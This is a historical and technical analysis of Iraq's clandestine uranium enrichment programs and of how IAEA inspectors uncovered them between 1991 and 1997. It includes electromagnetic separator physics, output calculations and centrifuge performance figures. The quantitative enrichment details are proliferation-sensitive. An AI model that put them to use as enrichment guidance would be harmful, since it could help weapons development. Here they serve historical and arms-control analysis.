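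- Building 245 was a smaller version of the same design, with room for about 20 more, and inspectors took it for the second stage of enrichment.
- In Building 57 a rail two meters above the floor carried heavy objects into pressure washers. The washers were the right size for a separator's vacuum chamber.
- Building 225 had enormous air filters. The inspectors presumed that Iraq wanted both to save valuable uranium and to keep telltale particles from escaping.

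The same day, the inspectors visited two halls at Al Hamath, just outside Tuwaitha's earth wall. Their military escort said the place was a truck repair shop, but Iraqi officials later called it a machine shop. The war had not damaged either hall, but Iraqi crews had emptied both and removed parts of the floor. The cranes were the same type as those at Tarmiya. One carried the name of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, and one had become strongly magnetized. The team concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

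This detective work correctly identified Tarmiya's purpose but was less accurate about the plant's history. Eight separators were operating there when the bombing began, and workers were assembling 17 more, as Iraq later told inspectors. The team had believed that the plant had never run and would have needed another 6 to 18 months to start. They could not tell from the building's surviving connections and cranes how many machines had been attached to them.

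The team still had not found a separator. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every earlier visit, but on 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at a military transport compound at Al Fallujah where, according to intelligence, Iraq had moved the crates. Davis and Kay believe this was the first no-notice inspection ever. The guards again refused entry but let a few inspectors climb a water tower inside the fence. From the top they saw a convoy of about a hundred trucks leaving by the back.

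Other members of the team drove some 30 km around the compound and caught up with the convoy. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of the load was only partly covered. The inspectors photographed all of it. Davis and Kay say that Iraqi security men fired on them, then stopped and searched them without finding the film. The *Washington Post* reported that the shots went into the air, apparently to scare the inspectors off. When the UN demanded to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different convoy, and the team took two days to establish that it did not carry the photographed items.

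The photographs showed coils, pole pieces and vacuum chambers. The IAEA had found plenty of suitable electrical equipment in Iraqi warehouses but did not consider any single piece proof, because ordinary industry used the same things. Magnet parts of this size and shape were much harder to attribute to ordinary industry. The inspectors got the photographs only by combining the defector's account of the process, overhead images that tracked the trucks, and an unannounced arrival at the gate. The photographs did not show whether the machines had ever separated any uranium, or whether Iraq wanted it for a bomb.

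### Iraq's admission

A delegation that included Hans Blix went to Baghdad at the start of July to ask for a full declaration. According to a trade-press report of the 2 July meeting, the chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission said the commission had no enrichment program, and Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz added that Iraq had no nuclear program outside the commission.

Five days later, facing a deadline from the Security Council, Iraq gave the IAEA's third inspection team a list of equipment and locations and admitted to enrichment work by electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods. Davis and Kay date the admission to May 1991, but that must be a slip, because the IAEA's report on the May and June inspections still describes the enrichment program as something the inspectors had worked out for themselves.

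The declaration was 29 pages long. Iraq said the program was peaceful and had been kept secret for national security. Iraq led inspectors to equipment that no search would have found quickly, because Iraqi crews had buried most of it at scattered points in the desert. The crews had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the iron was too thick.

According to press reports, Iraq had left the second EMIS plant, at Ash Sharqat, off the list. The inspectors reached it on 15 July. In August the fourth team had free access everywhere it went, but the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* notes that Iraqi officials were reluctant to name the suppliers of their centrifuge equipment. The officials also admitted that they had meant to deceive the third team on at least one point.

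The discovery led some analysts in Washington to overestimate how much enriched uranium Iraq had made. Iraq declared about half a kilogram, enriched to 4%. In the *Washington Post* of 10 July, analysts put Iraq's production at roughly 25 pounds (11 kg) of highly enriched uranium (HEU), and officials told the *New York Times* that Iraq probably had enough for at least one bomb. The second inspection team had been more careful. It assumed that each separator could make a gram of HEU a day and that five had run at Tuwaitha for at most two years, and it presented the resulting figure of about 3 kg as an upper limit. That was also well above the real amount, but the inspectors showed how they had calculated it.

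### The PC-3 records

Iraq continued to deny that it had worked on a bomb. *Iraq's bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that in mid-September Iraq's ambassador told the IAEA's annual conference in Vienna that inspectors were "guessing" about a weapons program that did not exist. The EMIS plants did not prove him wrong, because a state may enrich uranium for a reactor. Blix argued that a program costing several billion dollars was too expensive to be peaceful, but he was inferring its purpose from its cost.

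Kay led the sixth inspection, a team of about 45 people searching for documents. PC-3 had been moving its files since the inspections began, and inspectors had found almost no documents at any of its sites. At dawn on 23 September, the team entered a design center in Baghdad and found reports on an implosion bomb. *Iraq's bomb* dates the find to 22 September, but a UN catalog entry for the report by the IAEA (1991) lists that as the first day of the mission, and newspapers at the time, like Davis and Kay, give the 23rd. After a standoff of about five hours, Iraqi officials took the papers away.

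The next morning the team searched PC-3's personnel and purchasing offices, which were across the street from hotels the inspectors had used for months. A Pentagon official told the *New York Times* that a recent defector had identified the building and the room (*U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*). Davis and Kay say the inspectors had known about the target for some time. Both accounts could be true if the inspectors knew the address first and learned the room later.

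This time some inspectors walked out with documents and computer disks under their clothes. Iraqi forces then held the team in the parking lot from 24 to 28 September, in front of television cameras. The inspectors had a satellite telephone but no fax, so they read important pages aloud to headquarters and photographed others. Iraq (1991) complained in a letter to the Security Council that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by copying the personal files of its industrial staff. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, later said that Iraq was afraid Israeli agents would kill scientists whose names became public. The siege ended when the UN accepted an Iraqi proposal for a joint inventory of the papers.

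How much the team brought out is unclear. Newspapers at the time reported Kay's figures of 5,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and 3,000 photographs, but Davis and Kay later wrote of 70,000 pages. One progress report on the development of an implosion bomb mattered more than the quantity, because in it Iraq's own scientists stated what the program was for, which the machines had not shown.

Progress reports can be exaggerated, and they give little information about which parts of a design work. The next team therefore brought weapons experts, who went back repeatedly to the sites where they suspected Iraq had meant to test explosives. In a letter on 14 October, Iraq acknowledged research and studies on nuclear weapons. The IAEA valued the letter mainly because it confirmed that the September documents were genuine. The inspectors judged that Iraq's calculations and experiments had not yet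 produced a workable design.

On 21 October Iraq also admitted that it had built the Al Atheer complex partly to serve the weapons program. Baute writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq denied Al Atheer's purpose until 1995, but the IAEA's report on the October 1991 inspection is better evidence for the date. Baute, who directed the agency's Iraq office, may have meant that Iraq continued to dispute how central the site was. In March 1992 Iraqi officials spent four days in Vienna trying to persuade the IAEA of other uses for the site. The IAEA was not persuaded and had the key buildings blown up that spring.

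Iraq denied enrichment until inspectors had photographs of the magnets, and denied weapons work until they had the reports. The July declaration went well beyond what the photographs proved, since it also covered centrifuges, chemical enrichment and plutonium separation. But each admission came only after evidence had made denial hard to sustain, so work that inspectors had no evidence of might stay hidden.

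### The quiet years and Hussein Kamel

From 1992 the inspectors found little new. In February of that year they searched a site where informants had reported an underground plutonium reactor, and found no sign of one. By early 1994 they had removed all the HEU and plutonium from Iraq and overseen the destruction of the dedicated equipment and buildings. At talks in October 1993, Iraq finally provided information about its suppliers. The IAEA was then ready to regard Iraq's disclosure of its past work as complete if that information proved correct.

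There were some signs that the account of Iraq's program was incomplete. In May 1994 member states told the IAEA that Iraq had put significant resources into laser enrichment. A senior Iraqi official had given two written denials about laser enrichment in 1991. A team went to investigate in August 1994, and the IAEA then kept inspectors permanently in Baghdad.

On 8 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel arrived in Jordan. He was Saddam's son-in-law and had supervised all of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. Iraq's leaders had to assume that he would tell everything. According to the IAEA's report to the Security Council (1995), they invited the agency to Baghdad to receive information that they claimed Kamel had ordered officials to withhold. On 20 August, at the end of the visit, they handed over a huge store of documents. The agency put Iraq's disclosures at hundreds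 of thousands of pages.

UN officials did not interview Kamel until two days after that. The record of the conversation in Amman, UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File*, helps show how much he himself contributed. He confirmed that the centrifuge program had really been centered at Rashdiya, on a former Agriculture Ministry site north of Baghdad. Zifferero already knew about Rashdiya and asked why Iraq kept insisting that the work had been at Tuwaitha. Kamel answered that this was part of a strategy of hiding sites. He also said that officials had put nuclear information on microfiche, that a special guard unit was hiding computer disks, and that staff had been told to take papers home.

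Kamel denied that Iraq had run a crash program to turn reactor fuel into a bomb. When Zifferero described what the Iraqi government had just disclosed about its orders of August 1990, Kamel said that it was not true. The inspectors learned more about the program from what Iraq's leaders disclosed, out of fear of what Kamel might say, than from Kamel himself. If he had been the only source, they might have dropped the matter.

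### What four years of inspection had missed

Baute maintains that inspectors had broadly uncovered the program well before 1995. This is fair for the EMIS plants, the uranium and the main buildings. But inspectors had missed the crash program, even though it depended on fuel that the IAEA had under safeguards. They also lacked an accurate account of where Iraq had done its centrifuge work and how far that work had gone. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists centrifuges and the weapon's explosive package as the two subjects on which Iraq released the most new information.

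The crash program was hard to detect because the fuel it was meant to use was still there. In May 1991 the first team confirmed just over half of the irradiated HEU by identifying the fuel type and taking measurements. It counted the fuel elements that held another quarter of the material and inferred the rest from radiation readings. These checks showed that the material was present, but they could not show that Iraq had ordered its diversion nine months earlier and had run out of time.

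Iraqi officials also had a cover story for the missing paperwork. They had told the IAEA that the invasion of Kuwait brought the atomic energy commission's work to a virtual halt, and that centrifuge papers would have gone elsewhere because centrifuges were not part of PC-3 (IAEA, 1995). The first explanation hid the crash program, which ran during the months when work had supposedly stopped. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many documents and much equipment in the summer of 1991, which Baute considers its most damaging act of concealment.

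Interviews could not fill the gap, because until August 1995 Iraq usually produced a single spokesman for each technical subject, who could keep to an agreed story much more easily than a whole staff could. After Kamel left, inspectors could interview everyone relevant and compare their accounts with the original reports. The inspectors had also learned how PC-3 numbered and filed its papers, so they could tell which reports were missing and ask for them.

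Even then, Iraq was slow to answer some questions. The IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997) describes a discussion that May about secret purchasing. Iraqi officials first said that the intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, had played no part. After seeing documents that contradicted this, they said its role had been so small that they had forgotten it. They said that about 30 contracts had gone through the service's front company and that suppliers had delivered on only seven.

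The same report describes digging at burial sites with underground detectors. Near Lake Tharthar, the diggers recovered equipment from the gaseous diffusion and centrifuge programs. It was mostly wrecked, as Iraq had declared, but included many specialized valves in almost new condition. At a liquid-nitrogen plant, they found a few undeclared separator parts. Iraq also produced a 62-page list of equipment it had given to the special guard unit in early 1991, and inspectors had recovered about 70% of the items. The list did not cover equipment from the centrifuge group or the bomb designers at Al Atheer.

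By October 1997 the inspectors had made more than a thousand monitoring visits, most of them unannounced, and had found no trace of prohibited work in the previous six months. Their evidence formed what the IAEA called a "technically coherent picture" of the old program, which did not conflict significantly with Iraq's final declaration. Dillon (2002) summarizes these conclusions in *L'AIEA en Iraq* and adds that the agency had seen no indication that Iraq ever succeeded in making a nuclear weapon.

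The IAEA cautioned that no search of a whole country could entirely rule out small, easily hidden objects or activities. In December 1997, Iraq declared that five matters still open with the agency needed no further clarification. The IAEA (1997) replied that Iraq had given no basis for this claim, and planned to send another team to Baghdad later that month.

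## How the electromagnetic plants worked and how well they ran

The papers that inspectors took from PC-3's offices in September 1991 included monthly progress reports on Iraq's separators. Outsiders could use these reports, along with specifications that Iraqi engineers had handed over that summer, to compare the planned and actual output of Iraq's EMIS plants. By the autumn of 1990, Iraq had eight large separators running at an industrial site. In their best month, they produced about a twentieth of what their designers intended.

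### The path of an ion

A separator is a vacuum tank between the poles of a large electromagnet. The ion source sits at the start of the beam's path. In it, a heater turns uranium tetrachloride, a solid salt, into vapor, and an electric discharge knocks an electron off many of the uranium atoms, giving each a single positive charge. A high voltage pulls these ions out through a slit and accelerates them into a beam.

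The magnetic field pushes each ion at right angles to its direction of travel, so the ion moves in a circle. After half a turn it hits a graphite collector, which has one pocket for uranium-235 and another for uranium-238. The uranium-238 ions are heavier, so they move in a slightly wider circle and land further out.

Two equations give the size of the circle. An ion of mass m and charge q that crosses a voltage V gains the energy qV = ½mv², which fixes its speed v. In a field B the sideways force on the ion is qvB, and this has to equal mv²/r, the force that keeps a mass moving in a circle of radius r. Eliminating v leaves:

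r = √(2mV/q) / B

Davis and Kay give a nominal energy of 35,000 electronvolts for the ions in Iraq's test machines, which means an accelerating voltage of 35 kV. The large separators at Tarmiya had a beam radius of 1.2 m. The required magnetic field is √(2mV/q) divided by the beam radius, where m is the ion's mass, V the accelerating voltage and q the ion's charge. A uranium-238 ion has a mass of 3.95 × 10⁻²⁵ kg and a charge of 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so the square root is about 0.416. If Tarmiya used the same voltage, the field had to be 0.416 divided by 1.2, or about 0.35 tesla. An iron electromagnet can easily reach that strength, but these magnets had to hold it steady between pole faces 4.5 m across. One of them, with its coil, weighed more than 50 tons.

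The radius of an ion's path grows with the square root of its mass. Uranium-235 is lighter than uranium-238 by 3 parts in 238, so its radius is smaller by half that proportion, about 7.6 mm in 1.2 m. The ions land one diameter away from the source, so the gap between the two beams is twice as large, about 15 mm. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) gives a formula for the gap that yields the same figure.

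Fifteen millimeters would be enough to separate thin beams, but ions leave the slit at slightly different angles, and those that start off-center land short. Erkman and colleagues calculate that in the simplest kind of magnet, this blur is wider than the gap unless every ion starts within 6.4 degrees of the central direction. American engineers in the 1940s sharpened the focus by fitting shaped pieces of iron between the poles. A stronger current also spreads the beam because the ions repel one another, although a little gas left in the tank helps hold it together.

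Designers therefore have to trade purity against quantity. Erkman and colleagues put the practical limit for an industrial machine at about 100 milliamps (mA) per beam, and say that at such currents one pass enriches natural uranium to only 10 to 20%. A bomb program needs a second pass. Iraq planned to enrich uranium to 18% in its large separators, then to 93% in a smaller type with a beam radius of 0.6 m and weaker currents.

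The process runs in batches. Operators load the source, pump the tank down to a vacuum, steady the beam, collect for a while, then stop and open the tank. Chemists dissolve the enriched uranium out of the collectors and recover the feed that never reached them, much of which ends up on the tank's removable lining. According to the IAEA's report on its fourth inspection, reproduced in the United Nations' *Nota del Secretario General* (1991), each large separator at Tarmiya took 6 kg of uranium tetrachloride at the start of a run. That amount contains nearly 3.8 kg of uranium, of which less than 30 g is uranium-235.

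### From beam current to kilograms

Each uranium ion carries one charge, so the beam current shows how much uranium reaches the collectors. Each large separator had four ion sources, each designed to deliver 150 mA to its collector, for a total of 0.6 A per machine. That is 3.7 × 10¹⁸ ions a second, weighing about 1.5 milligrams. In a month of uninterrupted running, the machine would collect about 3.8 kg of uranium.

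The separators ran in batches, with interruptions, and Iraq's target was an "availability" of 55%, which Iraqi engineers defined as the share of a production run that a separator spent collecting uranium. Applying the 55% to a whole month gives about 2 kg of uranium per machine. About 14 g of this is uranium-235, at its natural share of 0.7%, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

Seventy such machines would collect almost 12 kg of uranium-235 a year, in about 65 kg of uranium enriched to 18%. Twenty smaller separators, with two sources each, would then enrich this uranium further. At 50 mA per source and 45% availability, they could collect about 70 kg of uranium a year, just enough to process the first stage's output. This explains why Iraq planned seventy large machines and twenty small ones. If chemists recovered all the uranium, the two stages would produce about 13 kg of weapon-grade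 uranium a year. An Iraqi planning study of September 1987, which Albright describes, gave a figure of 12.7 kg.

LEU feed would have made better use of the beams. A separator's current is fixed, and with natural uranium more than 99% of it carries uranium-238. Feed enriched to 2.5% contains about three and a half times as much uranium-235, so the first stage would collect uranium-235 about three and a half times as fast. The small separators would have limited the gain. The 1987 study projected only 27 kg a year from LEU, and reaching the hoped-for 40 to 50 kg would have required raising the small separators' currents to 100 mA per source.

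### Why Iraq chose electromagnets

The 1981 study that ranked EMIS first focused mostly on what Iraqi engineers could do by themselves. EMIS designs were public, and export controls did not cover the main equipment. The physics was straightforward, and Iraqi factories could make the main parts of a prototype. The uranium tetrachloride feed was fairly easy to make and handle, unlike the corrosive hexafluoride gas that diffusion and centrifuges need.

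The machines also suited an inexperienced workforce. A separator is large and stands still, whereas a centrifuge rotor spins so fast that small manufacturing errors can destroy it. Separators in the same stage work independently, so a breakdown in one doesn't stop the others. Iraqi scientists had already done some of the groundwork in the 1970s, when they worked on vacuum systems, magnets and ion sources. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a volume by the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, gives the same two main reasons, the open literature and Iraq's technical abilities.

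Davis and Kay add that electricity was cheap and abundant in Iraq, where large hydroelectric capacity stood idle much of the time. The power consumption that made EMIS unattractive elsewhere therefore mattered less.

Iraq's planners also recorded the drawbacks of EMIS. They expected it to need a long period of research before it produced anything significant, and the program was still in that period nine years after the study. EMIS was also expensive, used uranium inefficiently and required a great deal of labor, though the planners hoped that computers could replace some of the operators.

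### The test machines at Tuwaitha

Iraqi engineers called their separators "Baghdadtrons" and named each type after its beam radius in centimeters. Some features, especially the magnets, were more advanced than those of the American calutrons. The first type, the R40, had a current of only about 1 mA, and the engineers used it mainly to test insulation and linings. It first separated uranium in January 1986, about four years after the program began.

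Four bigger machines started up in Building 80 at Tuwaitha in 1987 and began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988. Three were R100s, designed to enrich natural uranium to 12%. The fourth, an R50, was to take their product to about 80%. Iraq originally planned to build the production plant from pairs of machines, with one large machine feeding one small one, but later switched to a plan with two separate stages and many machines in each.

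The R100s could reach their design currents of around 100 mA per source, but they typically enriched uranium to less than 8%. Iraq reported that the Tuwaitha machines made about 640 g of uranium, enriched to an average of 7.2%, from the spring of 1988 to the end of 1990.

Only 7.3 g of this was HEU, with an average enrichment of 24%. About 0.06 g of it exceeded 40%. The R50 made all the HEU in 1989, directly from natural uranium, after its operators had adjusted it for very high purity, which cut its output to almost nothing. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official, told Albright that this was a trick to quiet critics of Jaffar's program, which was far behind schedule. The production records fit that explanation, because they show HEU appearing suddenly in one period and never again, which would be odd if the engineers had found a way to make it routinely.

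### Tarmiya and its twin

Iraq signed the contract for Tarmiya in April 1987, before any of its machines had run at close to production currents. The buildings would cost about $110 million, and Iraq set aside another $55 million for the chemical recovery buildings and the power station. The main construction was due to finish in May 1990. Building 33 would house seventy R120s, and Building 245 would house twenty R60s. Iraq buried the site's power lines to hide how much electricity it used.

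Building 225 was to recover uranium from the linings of the R60s. Its designers had sized its pipes and vessels so that the uranium inside could not start an accidental chain reaction, a precaution that made sense only if they expected to handle HEU.

The 1987 study scheduled all 90 separators for installation between August 1989 and January 1993. By the end of that period, the plant would have made its first "goal quantity", the amount of weapon-grade uranium Iraq planned for its first bomb. The EMIS program set this amount at 15 kg. If the plant started with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5%, it would reach the goal by August 1991.

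The study did not name a source for this stock. Iraq held 1.77 tonnes of Italian uranium, enriched to 2.6%, under IAEA safeguards. The study's author told inspectors that someone had given him the figures and that he did not know about the Italian material. Albright thinks the match between the study's figures and the Italian stock strongly implies a plan to divert it, though Iraq never diverted it. Iraq was also looking for unsafeguarded LEU abroad, so the Italian figures may have been only a convenient basis for the calculation.

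A later schedule, from the end of 1988 or early 1989, called for the R120s to be installed in five batches. Iraq told inspectors that it never revised this schedule, even as the work fell behind.

| R120s in batch | Planned start | Planned completion | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | November 1989 | February 1990 | Eight installed, February to September 1990 |
| 17 | March 1990 | December 1990 | Work began in July 1990; none complete by January 1991 |
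| 10 | January 1991 | June 1991 | Not started |
| 18 | July 1991 | April 1992 | Not started |
| 18 | May 1992 | February 1993 | Not started |

Work on the first five R60s began in November 1990, but Iraq had not yet made all their main parts, and none was ready when the bombing began.

Davis and Kay write that installation of the separators began in January 1990, a month earlier than Albright has it. The fourth inspection team recorded that, according to Iraq, the eight machines started operating between 23 February and 10 September 1990. Installation of a machine that began running in late February could well have started in January, so the January and February dates probably mark different steps. Davis and Kay also count 17 more separators "in assembly", while Albright says that none of the second batch had been installed. These accounts can both be right, because when the bombing started,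 workers seem to have been putting in the magnets, vacuum systems and power supplies while factories were still making the ion sources and collectors.

Tarmiya's chemical recovery buildings were also unfinished, so staff sent the collectors back to Tuwaitha for processing. A new factory at Al Jesira, near Mosul, was meant to make the uranium tetrachloride on two lines, each with a capacity of 150 kg a day. Only one line had started, and it ran intermittently between February and November 1990. It produced 1.1 tonnes, enough to fill the large separators about 180 times. Iraqi staff admitted that the factory had serious design problems. They also had trouble getting graphite for the collectors.

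Iraqi contractors were building a twin of the Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat. They used the same plans with small adjustments, and no foreign firm worked on the site. Albright's figure of 200 km northwest of Baghdad is more accurate than Davis and Kay's 500 km from Tarmiya, which would put the plant beyond the Turkish border.

Iraq first planned to install separators in half of Tarmiya, then half of Ash Sharqat, then the rest of each. If an enemy had found and destroyed one plant, the other might have survived. Early in 1990, Iraq decided to finish Tarmiya first instead. It did not have enough trained people for one plant, let alone two, and housing was scarce around Ash Sharqat. Ash Sharqat was 80 to 90% built when aircraft bombed it, but Iraq had not planned to install separators there until the mid-1990s. Iraq declared that it had not installed any machines or used any uranium at the site.

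### What the separators produced

The table sets the design of each main type of separator against its results. The figures are Albright's, from Iraqi documents and declarations.

| Type and site | In operation by January 1991 | Design current per source (mA) | Design enrichment | Enrichment achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R100, Tuwaitha | 3 | 80–120 | 12% | Usually under 8% |
| R50, Tuwaitha | 1 | 25–40 | 80%, from 12% feed | 24% on average in 7.3 g, from natural feed |
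| R120, Tarmiya | 8 of 70 | 150 | 18% | About 4% |
| R60, Tarmiya | 0 of 20 | 50–100 | 93%, from 18% feed | Never ran |

Tarmiya's best month was November 1990, when the eight R120s made about 150 g of uranium enriched to about 4%, containing 6 g of uranium-235. At design currents and 55% availability, they would have collected about 115 g of uranium-235, so they achieved about 5% of their design output. The enrichment was also low. Enriching natural uranium to 18% takes a separation factor of about 30, but a 4% product corresponds to a factor of only about 6.

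The progress reports for 1990 record low currents, unreliable ion sources, and badly made parts in the vacuum chambers and linings. The current at a collector often stayed below 100 mA, against the design figure of 150 mA, and the total for a machine's four sources rarely exceeded 400 mA. Iraqi operators told the fourth inspection team that only 30% of the cycles in which they pumped a tank down to a vacuum ended in production.

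Iraq's target for the R120s was difficult if Erkman and colleagues are right that the practical limit for an industrial beam is about 100 mA. The R100s had worked near that limit, but the R120s were supposed to exceed it by 50%, with four beams in one tank instead of one or two.

Tarmiya made about 685 g of enriched uranium by Albright's account and about 600 g by Davis and Kay's, and both give an average enrichment of 4%. Including the 640 g from Tuwaitha, the EMIS program produced about 1.3 kg of LEU and almost no HEU. This material contained roughly 75 g of uranium-235. A goal quantity of 15 kg at 93% enrichment contains about 14 kg of uranium-235, so after nine years the program had collected around half of one percent of what it needed for a bomb.

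These totals come from Iraq, which had lied about much else, but several checks support them. The fourth team visited the factories that made the separators and found that their capacity matched the number of machines Iraq had declared. The monthly reports from Tuwaitha were internal papers that Iraq had tried to keep from the inspectors. The IAEA (1997) found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material by its own processes, HEU and plutonium combined. The Iraq Survey Group, however, wrote that Iraq was producing only "micrograms of enriched uranium" when the program ended. This is probably a slip, since it is far below what Iraq itself admitted and the Survey Group was mainly investigating what had happened after 1991.

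### The misread availability figure

In 1991 Iraq declared that the R100 separators at Tuwaitha had achieved 35% availability. Inspectors at first took this to mean that the machines had worked at their full design values 35% of the time. That would have been a respectable result for test equipment, and it suggested that Iraq had largely mastered the process.

Iraqi engineers defined availability narrowly, as the share of a run that a machine spent in continuous operation, however weak or badly separated its beam was. They divided each run into four phases: preparation, elementary operations, continuous operation and shutdown. Continuous operation usually began when operators opened the collector pockets. The calculation excluded the time between runs.

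The report for November 1990, one of the best months at Tuwaitha, shows how much difference this made. The three R100s made 26 runs, but only 14 reached the third phase. The others ended early because of faults such as short circuits in the ion source. Average availability was about 35%, as declared. But the machines collected only 44 g of uranium enriched to 6.5%, an amount they could have collected in 19% of the month at design current.

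For 1990 as a whole the gap was wider. Three R100s working at full output for 35% of the year should have produced about 900 g of uranium enriched to 7%. They made about 360 g, so they were effectively at design current for only 15% of the time. Reading the 35% as a measure of output would therefore overestimate production by a factor of two and a half. The second inspection team calculated its upper limit of 3 kg for Tuwaitha's output before Iraq declared anything, so this misreading does not explain that figure. By August the fourth team thought the true figure was much lower.

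Availability was just as poor a guide to output at Tarmiya. Iraq told the fourth team that the eight R120s had averaged 15% availability. Davis and Kay report that the ion sources in one of them were approaching 100 mA at 15 to 25% availability. A machine that collected at 100 mA 15% of the time would deliver about 18% of its design output, but the eight machines produced only 5% of their design output in November 1990, their best month.

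### How much Tarmiya could have made

Inspectors overestimated what the finished plant would produce. Soon after the inspections began, most put it at 12 to 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. This agrees with the calculation from beam currents, but it assumes steady operation at design values, which no R120 had come close to achieving. A few inspectors thought the plant could have made more than 20 kg a year, but Albright points out that this would require the R120s to collect uranium nearly 100% of the time.

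The higher figure had some basis. The fourth team learned that Iraq meant to make a second set of sources and collectors for each separator, so that staff could use a clean set while they serviced the other. New linings would be quicker to clean. Iraqi staff said they expected to improve on 55%, and the team thought it prudent to assume they would. Jaffar also gave inspectors the impression that his engineers had solved many of the problems of starting and running the machines. But the progress reports show that the program was still struggling to reach 55%. In 1996 Jaffar told Albright that after reaching 55%, his next step would have been better ion sources, higher currents and more efficient collection, rather than higher availability.

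Davis and Kay's estimate of 15 to 30 kg a year belongs with the early ones. They say it applies at the design levels of 150 mA of beam current and 55% of time in operation, but those levels would yield about 13 kg from natural uranium. Running the machines without a break would raise that only to about 24 kg, and reaching 30 kg would also take stronger beams or enriched feed. They also write that computer controls and good engineering had let Iraq raise the share of time in operation to more than 50%, but the low figures they report for a working R120 suggest that this was an aim or a design value.

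The two accounts differ mainly because they rest on different evidence. Davis was an accelerator expert who had examined the equipment and questioned the people who built it. He and Kay judged that the separators met the highest standards and that the engineers had solved the relevant problems in their prototypes, although they did not claim to know whether all seventy machines would have reached their design values. Albright studied the monthly production records, which list breakdowns that nobody could have seen in the recovered magnets. These records are the better evidence of how the plant was running in 1990. Davis and Kay's inspection of the hardware matters more for judging whether Iraq could have fixed the faults, and Albright largely agrees with them on that point.

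Albright believes Iraq could eventually have overcome the problems, since the technology is fairly simple. The fourth inspection team thought full capacity at Tarmiya might have been 18 to 36 months away, and expected any difficulties to cause only temporary delays. The IAEA's 1997 overview lists HEU production by EMIS among the areas where Iraq was close to success or well on the way.

That last judgment is hard to reconcile with the production figures unless it refers to the buildings, magnets and trained staff Iraq had assembled. Even if Iraq had finished the plant, seventy R120s running at the November 1990 rate would have collected only about 0.6 kg of uranium-235 a year and taken more than twenty years to produce a goal quantity. Albright's own low estimate for a plant with unimproved separators, a few kilograms a year, therefore looks too high. Iraqi engineers seem to have understood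 this. They told inspectors that the first batch of R120s, which the schedule had treated as the start of production, had in practice become another stage of research.

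## Centrifuges, bomb design and the size of the underestimate

While Jaffar's engineers struggled with the separators at Tarmiya, a rival group made faster progress with centrifuges. Its leader, Mahdi al Ubeidy, had run the gaseous diffusion work at Tuwaitha until the group broke away in August 1987. Inspectors mostly attributed the split to a clash between Ubeidy and Jaffar, and to the group's belief that EMIS would fail. Hamza gave Albright a less flattering version, in which Ubeidy boasted to Hussein Kamel that he could separate uranium by diffusion, and Kamel called his bluff. Saddam then moved the group to Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and put it under Kamel. Kamel's organization already dealt with German firms that supplied Iraq's arms and missile factories, and through them Ubeidy found people who had built centrifuges.

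### The centrifuge group at Rashdiya

The group started with a centrifuge that the American physicist Jesse Beams developed in the 1930s and 1940s, because the design was in the open literature. It used oil bearings, shook badly and consumed a lot of power. The engineers could not get it up to speed until they imported a German balancing machine, which showed that their rotating parts were badly machined. The centrifuge then exceeded 50,000 revolutions per minute, but with process gas inside it reached only 21,000 to 25,000, too slow to separate uranium noticeably. The group dropped the design in 1989. One Iraqi said the team might not have understood the German designs it received next without this experience.

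Those designs began to arrive in August 1988, when the German centrifuge experts Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse came to Baghdad with staff of H+H Metalform, a company that was already helping Iraq make missiles. Stemmler handed over about 70 classified reports, along with drawings of centrifuges with magnetic bearings, which a Munich firm had developed around 1970. From the spring of 1989 a third German, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 90 more secret reports and about 40 carbon-fiber rotor tubes. The Iraqis valued his manual skill. That year about 20 Iraqis also took courses at Interatom, which built centrifuge plants for Urenco. They later told inspectors that they had slipped into classified areas and copied the dimensions of the pipework.

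With one of Schaab's rotors, the group had a prototype spinning by about April 1990. It reached 60,000 revolutions per minute, with the rotor wall moving at about 450 meters per second. In July a second test stand began running with uranium hexafluoride. Albright reports that its best run, at the end of 1990, corresponded to 1.9 units of separative work a year. Inspectors thought that further adjustment might have raised this to 2.7. A thousand centrifuges at two units each would do 2,000 units of work a year. A kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 193 units, so such a plant would make about 10 kg a year, which was the centrifuge program's declared goal.

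Iraq began preparing to mass-produce centrifuges before it had a working prototype. In late 1988 it started ordering machinery and metals for a factory at Al Furat, south of Baghdad, knowing that the design would change and make some of the orders useless. Ordering early allowed many purchases to go through before suppliers grew suspicious. The materials Davis and Kay list include enough aluminum tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings and enough soft-iron cores for 10,000 motors. Iraq declared in 1991 that the factory would make 200 machines a year. Inspectors thought 600 more likely, and in 1996 Iraq said it had planned for 1,000 a year from 1992 and 4,000 after an expansion, though its own experts expected to reject many of the machines.

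The rotor was the weakest point of Iraq's centrifuge program. Iraq had not mastered making rotors from maraging steel, and the trade embargo of August 1990 kept the machine it had ordered for winding carbon-fiber rotors from reaching the country. The machine went from Switzerland through Singapore to Jordan, where it stayed until inspectors traced it in November 1995, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996).

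Iraq officially planned to have a thousand working centrifuges in 1994. The head of the program told Albright that 1997 or 1998 was more realistic, though he had no documents to support this and had strong reasons to play the program down. The CIA's *Iraq* (2002), written with the benefit of the inspectors' findings, judged that the program had probably been on track to make enough HEU for a weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s. That estimate seems fair, since the group had two test stands, good designs and a half-equipped factory, but had not yet connected two centrifuges to each other.

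### Diffusion, chemical enrichment and plutonium

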